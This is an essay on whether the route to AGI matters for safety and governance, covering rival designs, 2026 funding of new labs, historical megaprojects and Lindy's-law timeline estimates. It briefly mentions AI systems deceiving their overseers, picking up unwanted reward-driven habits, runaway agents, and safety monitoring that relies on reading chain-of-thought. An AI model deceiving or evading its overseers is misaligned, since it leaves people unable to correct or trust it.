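# Does the Route to AGI Matter for AI Safety and Governance?

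## The question, the routes and the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Many of the largest AI companies hope to build one within a decade. They work mainly on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers first train to predict text and other data and then train further with feedback and rewards. Researchers disagree about whether LLMs can become AGI and whether the answer matters. Some think AGI would bring the same dangers whatever its design, while others think the design determines when AGI comes, how it behaves and which precautions work.

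The dispute often starts when a sceptic says that LLMs will never be AGI and that fear of AGI is therefore premature. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and has since founded AMI Labs, argued along these lines in a Paris lecture in September 2026. He called LLMs very limited and not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, according to *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* in the French outlet Alliancy (2026). He said that only an AI superior to people could bring the dangers that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warns of, and he does not expect one within three years. Newport argued in the same month, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that getting from today's AI to anything of that kind still requires many key inventions.

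The usual reply accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that if LLMs stall, someone will look for what works instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the same objection in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they discuss LLMs because LLMs are what currently works, and that their warning was never about LLMs in particular. Alliancy's reporter ended the account of LeCun's lecture with a similar thought, that if LeCun is right, the systems to worry about are the ones he wants to build.

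### AGI, superintelligence and route

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). There is still no agreed definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares how companies describe AGI: OpenAI's definition is about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, Google's is about being at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes a common view of AGI as matching human performance at all tasks. Researchers also set different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive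 tasks. Byrnes, a safety researcher, reserves the term for a system that could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

Some of the disagreement arises because people define AGI differently. A sceptic with a demanding definition and a worrier with a modest one can agree about what every existing machine can do and still disagree about whether AGI is near. AI could also do harm before it meets the more demanding definition. Newport, who thinks superintelligence may be impossible, still expects "more cyber mayhem" if the LLM companies carry on as they are.

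Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. Genewein and colleagues have in mind a system that would, at the least, reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had worked on a single problem for ten years.

None of these definitions specifies a mechanism. Burnell and colleagues leave it out deliberately. They propose testing a system on ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing its scores with those of a broad sample of adults. They assess what the system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but it cannot settle whether the mechanism matters for safety. Two systems built on different principles could get identical scores on all ten faculties and both qualify as AGI, yet one might be more inclined to take risks or to deceive the people in charge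 of it. Burnell and colleagues call such inclinations propensities and say that evaluators need to test for them separately.

A route, then, is the combination of design, training method and resources by which developers reach AGI. Routes can differ in at least four respects:

- the architecture, that is, the structure of the network and the way information moves through it (today's LLMs are transformers, a design from 2017);
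- the training signal, meaning what developers correct the system against;
- the compute, or quantity of arithmetic, that training takes;
- whether the result is one system or a large number of them working together.

A developer can change one of these and leave the others alone, as has already happened with the training signal for LLMs. LLMs began as predictors of human text. They are still called LLMs and are still mostly transformers, but Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial tasks with rewards, have begun to use more compute than the original text prediction.

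That shift is from imitation learning towards reinforcement learning (RL). Imitation learning means training a system to produce what people would produce in the same situation, as when a new waiter copies how an experienced colleague greets guests and carries plates. RL means training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, as when a waiter who gets no instruction tries different manners and keeps whatever brings bigger tips. The second waiter may pick up habits that no colleague ever had, including a few that the restaurant's owner would dislike.

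### The routes that people pursue or propose

The main route today is LLMs with more reinforcement learning. Developers keep the pretrained text predictor, add reward-based training and let the model reason for longer before it answers. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current approach is not enough for human-level AGI, and they describe a large research effort to add what is missing: much longer memory, learning that continues after release, and more robust decisions in interactive settings.

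Other developers start from world models, which are learned models that predict what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions. An agent with a world model can try out several plans internally and act on the best. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to build such models.

Brain-like AGI is Steven Byrnes's term for a possible future system that learns and plans by the principles he thinks the human brain uses. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and that nobody yet knows how this algorithm works. A brain-like AGI would run an algorithm of that type without copying any particular person's brain.

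General competence might also come from many cooperating agents, none of which is general alone. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes virtual economies in which competence is spread across specialised agents, and Genewein and colleagues compare such collectives to a research institution, which can solve problems that no single polymath could. Both works discuss collectives as a route from AGI to superintelligence. Fletcher and Khan apply the idea to AGI itself, and ask which combination of models, tools and institutions could produce general intelligence.

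Whole brain emulation means running a detailed simulation of a particular brain on a computer. Engineers would have to scan the brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, then model how each part behaves. They might never need to understand how the whole brain produces thought. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If it worked, the emulation would start out with one person's memories and character, unlike a system built by any other route discussed here.

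The boundaries between these routes are not sharp. Genewein and colleagues separate "evolutions" of the present approach, such as better memory or continual learning, from "paradigm shifts", such as a wholly new architecture or a new way of optimising it. They consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict. An LLM that had acquired a world model and learned on the job could be classed as either. Whether LLMs "become AGI" may depend on how much of the system a developer can replace before people stop calling it an LLM. For safety, it is more useful to ask in which of the four respects the system has changed, and by how much.

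### The argument in four steps

The view that the route makes no difference has a definite structure, though its defenders seldom spell out all of it.

1. Some algorithm for general intelligence exists.
2. Developers with enough money and talent will switch routes until one works. Together with step 1, this gives the arrival claim: AGI will come by some route, whichever one that turns out to be.
3. AGI's main dangers come from its capability and not from its design. This is the same-danger claim.
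4. Safety work and rules may therefore ignore the route. This is the planning claim.

People are the standard evidence for step 1. Humans found companies and invent sciences, so, as Byrnes puts it, some algorithm can clearly do those things. (Anyone who thinks that minds do something no computer could do will get off here.)

Step 2 forecasts what companies will do once their current approach stops working, so their present behaviour is hard to use as evidence for it. LeCun complains that the big developers are all working on LLMs and that none dares to stop for fear of falling behind. He is describing firms whose approach still works, which makes his complaint a weaker reason to doubt that they will switch than it sounds. Step 2 also doesn't specify a date, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2100 can both accept it.

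The third step, the same-danger claim, is that capability by itself accounts for most of the danger, so swapping one design for another at the same level of ability would change little. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim, which nearly everyone accepts, that high capability is necessary for the danger. Even LeCun holds that only an AI superior to people could bring the catastrophes Amodei describes. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues for the stronger claim on the grounds that a system that understands nature deeply enough to give us great benefits will also make dangerous technologies easier to reach, however engineers built it.

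A reader can accept the first three steps and still reject the fourth, because equally dangerous things can need different controls. Fire burns people whatever the fuel, but a firefighter has to know the fuel because water spreads burning oil. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need so little compute that tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could train one. If he is right, monitoring every giant data centre would help a government only a little. That would count against the planning claim even if brain-like AGI were, once built, exactly as dangerous as an LLM of equal ability.

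Hardly anyone defends the planning claim explicitly, but Byrnes thinks people still assume it out of habit. He guesses, from impression rather than a survey, that over 95% of the people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance picture a continuous path from LLMs to superintelligence. He says many of them will readily agree, if asked, that the algorithms might change on the way, but then answer every other question as if no change were coming.

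"The route matters" can mean several things. It may be a claim about timing, since AGI could come from extending present systems, or it could require a discovery and then arrive with little warning. It may be about danger, if one design is more likely than another to deceive its overseers at the same level of ability. It may be about research, since some safety methods rely on reading the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before it answers or acts, and these methods can't be used on a system that writes no such text. Or it may be about law, since a rule triggered by training compute doesn't cover a system that needs little of it. Some of these claims could be true and others false. A new design might delay AGI by a decade without changing its dangers, or arrive on schedule and make half of today's safety research unusable.

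### Who leans which way

Nielsen states the same-danger claim most plainly when he says it "doesn't matter" for his argument whether superintelligence comes through LLMs or something else. Yudkowsky and Soares take a similar view. They expect the field to find other approaches if LLMs fall short, and they warn about superintelligence from any source. Alexander defends the arrival claim and adds that a change of route need not cause much delay. Genewein and colleagues do not commit to a single route, and they recommend research on the limits of superintelligence that would hold under any paradigm.

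Newport rejects the arrival claim, or at least sees no grounds for it. He wants governments to intervene against the LLM companies in particular because he blames their conduct, not AI research in general. LeCun accepts that an intelligence greater than ours will probably emerge one day, but he said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed bad system design for this year's incidents with runaway AI agents.

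Two writers think the route to AGI affects how dangerous it would be, but they disagree about whether LLMs are the more dangerous route. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, said in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that "you can't really align" LLMs, that is, make them reliably pursue what their developers or users intend. Byrnes expects whatever replaces LLMs to be much harder to align than they are.

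## Whether money and talent are enough to reach AGI by some route

The human brain is good evidence for the first half of the arrival claim, that some algorithm for general intelligence exists. The second half, that developers will keep changing routes until one works, is less certain because it depends on what investors, engineers and governments would do if a favoured approach fell short.

### What the human brain proves

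A person can learn a language in a few years, and go on to design bridges or argue cases in court, with a brain that runs on about 20 watts. General intelligence is therefore physically possible and doesn't inherently require much power. To conclude that a computer program could have it too, we must also assume that a computer can reproduce whatever neurons do that matters for thinking, which most AI researchers accept.

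None of this shows how hard AGI will be to build. People in 1500 could see from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but the Wright brothers only achieved powered flight in 1903, with a machine that did not flap its wings. The Sun similarly shows that fusion power is possible, but physicists still can't copy its method of squeezing hydrogen under the weight of a star.

The amount of computing AGI would need is uncertain too. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith reviewed several ways of estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. One of the main methods gave a range from 10^13 to 10^17, a ten-thousandfold difference. These estimates cover running a finished mind but not finding its design. Evolution produced that design by trial and error in whole populations of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody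 knows how much of that search developers would have to repeat.

### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general rule that would cover AGI, the technological completion conjecture. He stated it in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and again in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the conjecture, as long as scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A technology is possible if physical laws and the available materials allow it.

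Bostrom argues that research priorities only affect the order in which capabilities arrive. Funders who favour one line of work will get some capabilities sooner. The neglected ones will come later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the neglected route easy enough to need very little effort. In a small example from AI, LeCun and his colleagues took three days of computer time in 1989 to train a network to read handwritten digits. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained a copy on a laptop in about 90 seconds.

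Bostrom himself says the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people never reach it, however long they try. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while research in general continues. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop.

The claim is hard to test, because a believer can always answer "not yet" when someone points to a missing technology, but it can still help sceptics clarify their doubts. In a shorter essay with the same title, Bostrom suggests that people who doubt some future technology should consider whether they doubt that it is feasible or only that it will come soon. He asks them to imagine having fifty years to develop it, then two hundred, then ten thousand. Much scepticism about AGI seems to be about timing. Newport's complaint that key inventions are missing, for example,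 is no reason to think people will still lack them in two centuries.

But because the conjecture has no deadline, it gives only limited support to the arrival claim. People who say that developers will "get there anyway" usually mean today's companies, or at least this century. Bostrom's argument would be just as sound if AGI took a thousand years and its inventors worked for institutions that don't exist yet. He also allows that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, so someone could accept everything he says and still think the route to AGI matters a great deal.

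### Whether effort moves between routes

For AGI to arrive while today's companies are around, somebody has to pay for other routes before general progress makes them easy. Investors funded several in 2026. AMI Labs, LeCun's world-model company, raised $1.03 billion in March, according to Observer. It had about a dozen employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. World Labs, a world-model company run by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in February, according to ABC Money's *AI World Models Funding Explodes To $1B For LeCun Startup* (2026).

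David Silver, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April he raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised him. His route has little in common with today's LLMs. Huang and Lin, two partners at Sequoia, which co-led the round, describe it in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is supposed to learn everything from the consequences of its own actions. Four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues have joined him, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026).

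Safe Superintelligence is harder to classify. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, he has raised a reported $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that he has said publicly only that he has some promising ideas and wants to investigate them, so outsiders can't tell whether those ideas amount to a new route.

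Singh also cites *The Economist*, which counted 29 such "neolabs", new companies that put research before products, and found that they had raised a total of $23 billion in two years. Some of them build ordinary LLMs, so those pursuing other routes must have raised less than that.

Companies spend far more on the present approach than on the alternatives. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). At the third-quarter rate, it takes them about a day and a half to spend as much as AMI Labs, World Labs and Ineffable raised between them. The comparison is rough because the capital figure includes ordinary cloud computing and, for Amazon, warehouses.

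LeCun objects to this imbalance. He told the VivaTech conference in June that much of Silicon Valley has become "LLM-pilled" and that the result is a "monoculture" of systems with the same limits. His own career offers evidence for and against this complaint. By his account, AMI Labs began as a project inside Meta with Mark Zuckerberg's support and became harder to pursue there as Meta turned to catching up with its competitors, so even a very rich company gave up an alternative to LLMs. However, investors then gave him a billion dollars to continue the work elsewhere, while LLMs were still improving and no replacement was needed.

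A billion dollars may also be plenty at this stage, because new methods often need vast sums only when researchers scale them up. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on two graphics cards made for video games. Its results led much of the field to take up deep learning. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. By the time a new method is ready to scale, the data centres will already exist, and many of their chips can run other kinds of network. Ineffable has already arranged to use Google's computers.

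Fletcher and Khan are less confident that the field would notice a better route. They find that the main decisions behind today's products were commercial: OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019, its sale of access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model, and the alliances between AI labs and cloud companies. In their view the present path "has not been the result of a neutral technical optimisation process", and people chose what now looks inevitable. Other projects thrived when they fitted a commercial opportunity and stalled when they needed years of protection or produced results slowly.

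They add two reasons the pattern could last. The leading labs hire from one small pool of people, who carry the same habits from job to job and may avoid methods that would perform worse at first. Nvidia also supplies so much of the hardware that its decisions about what to support limit which architectures the labs can realistically try. Even well-funded newcomers can lose people to the incumbents. Three senior researchers who had left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab, another neolab, returned to OpenAI together in January 2026.

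This is a good argument against the idea that companies search all possible designs and pick the best, but a weaker one against the claim that money and talent are enough to reach AGI by some route. Fletcher and Khan start from successful products and work backwards, so they were likely to find commercial motives behind each choice of design. Companies that follow profit would also have a strong reason to leave LLMs if LLMs stopped being profitable. The claim is in most danger if the only workable route needs twenty years with nothing to sell. Private investors might never fund it, and AGI would then have to wait for a government, a patient billionaire or the general progress that Bostrom describes.

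### Other goals that had money and talent

Governments and companies have spent large sums on developing difficult technologies before, with mixed results. The figures below are approximate and, except for the one for the genome, not adjusted for inflation.

| Goal | Cost | Timetable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Manhattan Project) | $2 billion | Began in earnest in 1942 | First test in July 1945 |
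| Moon landing (Apollo) | $26 billion | President Kennedy's 1961 deadline: the end of the decade | Landing in July 1969 |
| Human genome | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | 15 years from 1990 | Complete in 2003, apart from about 8% that took until 2022 |
| Fusion power (ITER, the international test reactor, alone) | €5 billion at first, now over €20 billion | 2006 agreement, with first operation due in 2016 | Research operation now due in 2034 |
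| Thinking computers (Japan's Fifth Generation project) | $400 million | Ten years from 1982 | Prototypes that industry hardly used |
| Driverless cars | $100 billion by 2022, a McKinsey estimate | Google's Sergey Brin in 2012: within five years | Paid rides in some cities, years late |

Funding doesn't distinguish the projects that succeeded from those that failed. Driverless cars received more money than the Human Genome Project and the Manhattan Project combined, even after adjusting for inflation. The Fifth Generation project was cheap, but it is hard to see how a larger budget would have helped.

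The successful projects built on existing knowledge. Chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in 1938, nearly four years before the Manhattan Project took shape, and physicists soon understood why a chain reaction should be possible. Yuri Gagarin had already orbited the Earth when Kennedy set his deadline for a Moon landing. Geneticists could read DNA in 1990 and mainly needed to do it faster and more cheaply. In each case, people could define success exactly and test parts of the solution before the whole existed.

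The Manhattan Project is also the best historical support for the idea that well-funded developers change routes. Its leaders funded several methods of making bomb fuel at once because nobody knew which would work. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos found that their simplest bomb design would fail with reactor-made plutonium, which splits too readily on its own. They dropped the design, reorganised the laboratory around a harder one, and tested it successfully about a year later.

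Fusion shows that knowing the physics is sometimes not enough. Engineers set off a thermonuclear explosion in 1952, but hot plasma proved much harder to confine for controlled fusion than early researchers expected. Each large experiment takes a decade or more to build, so researchers learn slowly. Fusion has also not been fully funded. In 1976 American planners set out several possible budgets for it, and spending later fell below the level at which they expected never to get a power plant.

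Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry made a different mistake with the Fifth Generation project. It committed early to one route, special parallel hardware that would reason by formal logic, and kept to it while ordinary computers caught up. The project's planners wanted machines that could understand speech and translate between languages. Both capabilities arrived a few decades later through neural networks on general-purpose chips, as one would expect if Bostrom's conjecture is right.

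Driverless cars come closest to AGI in one respect, because they must handle situations that can't all be listed in advance. Companies gave impressive demonstrations early, then spent years trying to make the cars handle rare events. Several gave up, including Argo AI in 2022 and General Motors' robotaxi business, Cruise, in 2024. Waymo kept going with money from Google's parent company and now sells rides in cars without a driver.

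Which of these projects AGI resembles depends on what is still missing. If LLMs need only better memory and more reward-based training, AGI is rather like the genome project, because the basic method exists and needs only to be scaled up and refined. If AGI needs a principle that nobody has found, no earlier project is a good guide, because even fusion researchers knew which reaction they wanted. AI has faster feedback than fusion, since a team can try a new training method in weeks. It also has far more money, with four companies spending in 2026 roughly twice Apollo's total cost after inflation. Six famous cases can't give a success rate, but they show that rich and talented organisations sometimes miss a deadline by decades.

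### What could stop the search

If the LLM boom fails, funding for other routes to AGI could shrink too. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, says that developers might meet an obstacle they don't foresee and that the result "could be a real [financial] crash", though he thinks continued progress is more likely (Milmo, in *‘We could hit a wall’*). A crash would affect other routes because they share some of the same backers. Nvidia invested in both AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence, and a collapse in demand for its chips would leave it with less to invest.

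Milmo wrote in January that the largest companies had some protection because their ordinary businesses earned enough cash to pay for much of the building. By October that protection had weakened. The combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. After the results, investors took about $900 billion off the value of those three companies and Microsoft. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) notes that the four can no longer pay for their investment out of their own earnings.

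Still, a fall in share prices need not end research. The same editorial reports that revenue at Google's cloud business more than doubled in a year, so customers are paying for at least part of what the companies have built. A crash would also leave behind data centres that outsiders could rent cheaply. AI research has continued through worse downturns. Funders lost faith in the field in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, but a few university groups kept working on neural networks with little money, and today's LLMs descend from their work. If that history is a guide, a crash would delay other routes, perhaps for a long time, but would not end work on them.

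Much of AI's recent progress has come from rapid growth in computing power and in the number of researchers. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours says he thinks this growth will be hard to keep up past about 2030, as companies gradually run short of money, electricity, chips and trained people. One reply is that a very large effort would continue even if growth stopped. If computing power quadrupled every year and then levelled off, each later year would still supply about three times as much as all the years before the plateau combined.

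That reply would be stronger if each discovery took the same amount of effort. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, constant effort will produce slower and slower progress. Developers hope that AI systems will do more of the research. Junhyuk Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first to use AI to discover new learning algorithms, according to Kahn. Nobody has shown that such systems can find a whole new route to AGI.

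Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, raises an objection about whether people will build AGI at all, not just when. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that people often decline technologies that look valuable. AI Impacts has collected cases under the name "resisted technological temptations". Grace's examples include human cloning, the genetic modification of people, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). Another is vaccines against group A streptococcus, which American regulators prohibited in 1979 after a safety scare in a late-1960s trial, lifting the ban only in the 2000s. Countries mostly left human cloning alone without a worldwide treaty forcing them to. If AGI joined this list, the second of Bostrom's exceptions would apply, because nobody would build AGI even though people could and research in general continued.

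Some of the examples are only postponements, and the vaccine trials did resume. A more serious reply is that AI can make money at every stage of development. A cloning company has little to sell until it produces a baby that most of the public doesn't want it to produce, whereas an AI company can sell each improvement to existing customers and use the revenue to fund the next. Refusing AGI would mean stopping partway through a series of profitable products, with no obvious place to stop. Grace answers such arguments by saying that a technology likely to kill its makers isn't truly in their interest, so the temptation to build it is smaller than it looks, but this helps only if the makers believe it. Her cases do show that "someone will always build it" is not a general law, and that the arrival claim needs a condition about what societies allow.

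### The version of the claim that survives

If well-funded AI research continues for long enough, and governments and the public allow it, someone will probably build AGI by some route, even if LLMs turn out to be a dead end. The existence of the human brain makes it unlikely that AGI is too hard to build. The Manhattan Project and the new companies of 2026 are evidence that people with money and talent do try other routes, sometimes before they have to.

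The claim that money and talent are enough to reach AGI by some route rebuts the argument that AGI will never come because LLMs have limits. Anyone who still thinks AGI will never come has to show that brains do something computers can't, that the search will end early, or that people will refuse to build it. The claim isn't certain, since an unprofitable route could wait a very long time for a sponsor. It also doesn't imply that the present leaders will get there, or that money can buy a missing idea on schedule.

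## How a change of route would shift the date and the warning time

A sceptic about LLMs can relax about AGI only if developers would need a long time to find something better. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs a discovery as big as the LLM should give a 25% chance to that discovery happening within three years.

### Alexander's estimate

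Alexander uses Lindy's law, whose name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians theorised about how long shows would run. According to the law, things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. If something has gone on for *a* years, the chance that it goes on for at least *t* more is:

a / (a + t)

Here the formula applies to the wait for a new paradigm, meaning an advance that changes how researchers build AI. The transformer appeared in 2017, so the wait for its successor has lasted nine years. The formula equals one half when *t* is nine, so the median remaining wait is nine years. It equals three quarters when *t* is a third of *a*, so there is a 25% chance that the wait ends within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010. For an advance of that size, the median remaining wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it ends within about five.

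He chose these two advances by asking what the latest advance is that both AGI and LLMs would build on. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Critics such as LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with LLMs, so the missing discovery should be about as big as the transformer or, at most, deep learning. LLM enthusiasts also expect AGI in roughly three to five years, so he thinks needing a new paradigm doesn't push AGI into the distant future.

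The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Alexander stresses the early end of the range because he is answering people who think they can ignore it.

### Whether the rule suits AI research

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander defends Lindy's law as a default for people who don't know what drives a process. He imagines a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and passes one with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If the geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence, but if it erupted ten minutes ago, another within the hour is likely, with an 86% chance under Lindy's law.

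The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published the same formula in 1993 and applied it to Broadway plays, the Berlin Wall and the human species. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), the physicist Carlton Caves argues that the usual derivations of the formula are wrong. About half the dogs in a large random sample are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a particular twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. For each of six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died. A dog's lifespan is a natural time scale, and Caves would use the formula only where nobody can identify one.

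AI paradigms have no known lifespan, so Alexander's argument is easier to defend than Gott's was for the dogs. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, also shows that the pattern doesn't require things to become more durable with age. If breakthroughs come at a fixed but unknown rate, each year without one is evidence that the rate is low, so the expected wait gets longer. Alexander's exact formula follows if every possible rate seemed equally likely at the start.

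That is an odd starting point, because it implies that in 2018, one year after the transformer, there was an even chance of another advance as big within a year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, found the same flaw in Laplace's rule of succession, a close relative of the formula. He first treated every year since the field's founding in 1956 as a failed attempt at AGI, which gave a 20% chance of success by 2036. But the same rule would have given AI researchers a 50% chance in their first year. When Davidson replaced that 50% with about 1 in 300, his own judgment of how hard AGI looked at the outset, the chance by 2036 fell to 4%. His overall estimate, which also counted researchers and computing power, was 8%.

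Davidson's correction, applied to Alexander's case, adds the nine years that have passed since 2017 to the median wait someone would have expected then. The sum is the new median wait from today. A person who expected 20 years would now have a median of 29 more, and a 25% chance within about ten. A person who expected five would have a median of 14 and a 25% chance within about five. The answer therefore depends heavily on how hard someone judges such discoveries to be, and Alexander's formula was meant to avoid that judgment.

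Calendar years may also be the wrong thing to count. Alexander made this point himself in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, noting that new apocalyptic weapons were more likely in the twentieth century than in a century around 184,500 BC. Far more people work on AI now than in 2017. If the total research done since then doubles every four years (an invented figure), the formula gives a median wait of four years instead of nine. Davidson found that counting researchers or computing power instead of years raised his estimates by a factor of two to four.

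Alexander expects this growth to outweigh the difficulty of finding new ideas once researchers have used up the easy ones. He calls his figures a useful upper bound, but that is too strong, because they give a one-in-four chance that AGI will arrive after 2053.

The starting point matters at least as much. The table applies the formula to the landmarks on Alexander's list and to the founding of the field.

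| Starting point | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of AI research, 1956 | 70 | 23 years | 70 years |
| Multilayer perceptron (an early layered neural network), 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
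| Models that reason at length before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |

People who think AGI needs only another advance like the 2024 one should expect it very soon, while those who think it needs an idea as basic as layered networks should expect to wait decades. The arithmetic doesn't show which view is right.

The list also allows a small test of the formula. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, the formula would have given a median date of 1985 for the next landmark. The landmark came in 2010, 43 years after the perceptron. The formula would have given a 21% chance of a date of 2010 or later, so this one case doesn't refute it, but it is a reason not to treat the median as a schedule.

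Finally, an advance as big as the transformer might not be the one AGI requires. If only one in three such advances would be enough, the chance of getting the required one within three years drops from 25% to 10%.

### Whether a new paradigm would be useful at once

Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. If a new paradigm took as long, one invented in 2029 would not produce a comparable system until 2034. Alexander argues that developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and would not have to repeat that work now that the data centres exist. Byrnes adds in *Foom & Doom 1* that the field has trained a large pool of experts since then.

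But developers also spent those years learning how to use the transformer. Alexander's own list includes a separate landmark in 2022, training on human feedback, which turned text predictors into usable chatbots. A new paradigm might need similar discoveries, and spare data centres would speed up the search for them but not guarantee success. The delay could plausibly be anything from a few months to five years or more.

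Alexander argues that a change of route might leave no visible gap in progress. Companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep getting better. If scaling stops helping, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try the proposals they already have. He then expects one of them to work and progress to resume from where LLMs stopped, at about the same speed. Extrapolating LLM progress would then be the best way to forecast AI, even if LLMs never become AGI.

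The air speed record, which Alexander discusses in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, fit this pattern for a while. When propellers reached their limit, engineers replaced them with jets, and the record kept rising. But it has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976 because nobody wanted to pay for the next step.

This argument also fits badly with his Lindy calculation. If companies can produce a new paradigm within months of needing one, the nine years since the transformer are weak evidence of how long the next one will take. If those years are informative, a stall in 2028 could easily last a decade. The restart argument works best for ideas that already exist and lack only computing power, as many deep learning ideas did in the 1990s. It works less well for brain-like AGI, because nobody yet knows the algorithm. There is also little reason to expect a new method to start at the level LLMs have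 reached. It could start well below them, or, as Byrnes expects, attract little notice and then pass them quickly.

### Combining the routes in one forecast

A forecaster doesn't have to decide whether LLMs will become AGI. Let *p* be the chance that LLMs, with the additions developers are now making, are enough. Then:

P(AGI by a date) = *p* × P(by then if LLMs suffice) + (1 − *p*) × P(by then if they don't)

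The inputs below are invented for illustration. If LLMs suffice, suppose the chance of AGI is 40% by 2031 and 80% by 2036. If they don't, suppose AGI arrives as soon as the next transformer-sized advance is usable. Alexander's formula then gives a 36% chance of AGI by 2031 and 53% by 2036. If AGI instead arrives five years after the advance is usable, those chances fall to 0% and 36%, because the advance has to come five years earlier.

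| Chance that LLMs suffice (*p*) | AGI by 2031, no lag | AGI by 2031, five-year lag | AGI by 2036, no lag | AGI by 2036, five-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 36% | 77% | 76% |
| 50% | 38% | 20% | 66% | 58% |
| 10% | 36% | 4% | 55% | 40% |

Without a lag, the LLM enthusiast and the LLM sceptic have almost the same probability of AGI by 2031, at 40% and 36%, which illustrates Alexander's point. With a lag, the probabilities are 36% and 4%. The dispute about LLMs therefore matters a lot for the next few years if a new paradigm needs time to mature, and hardly at all if it doesn't. By 2036, even the sceptic's probability with a lag is 40%, which is too high to ignore.

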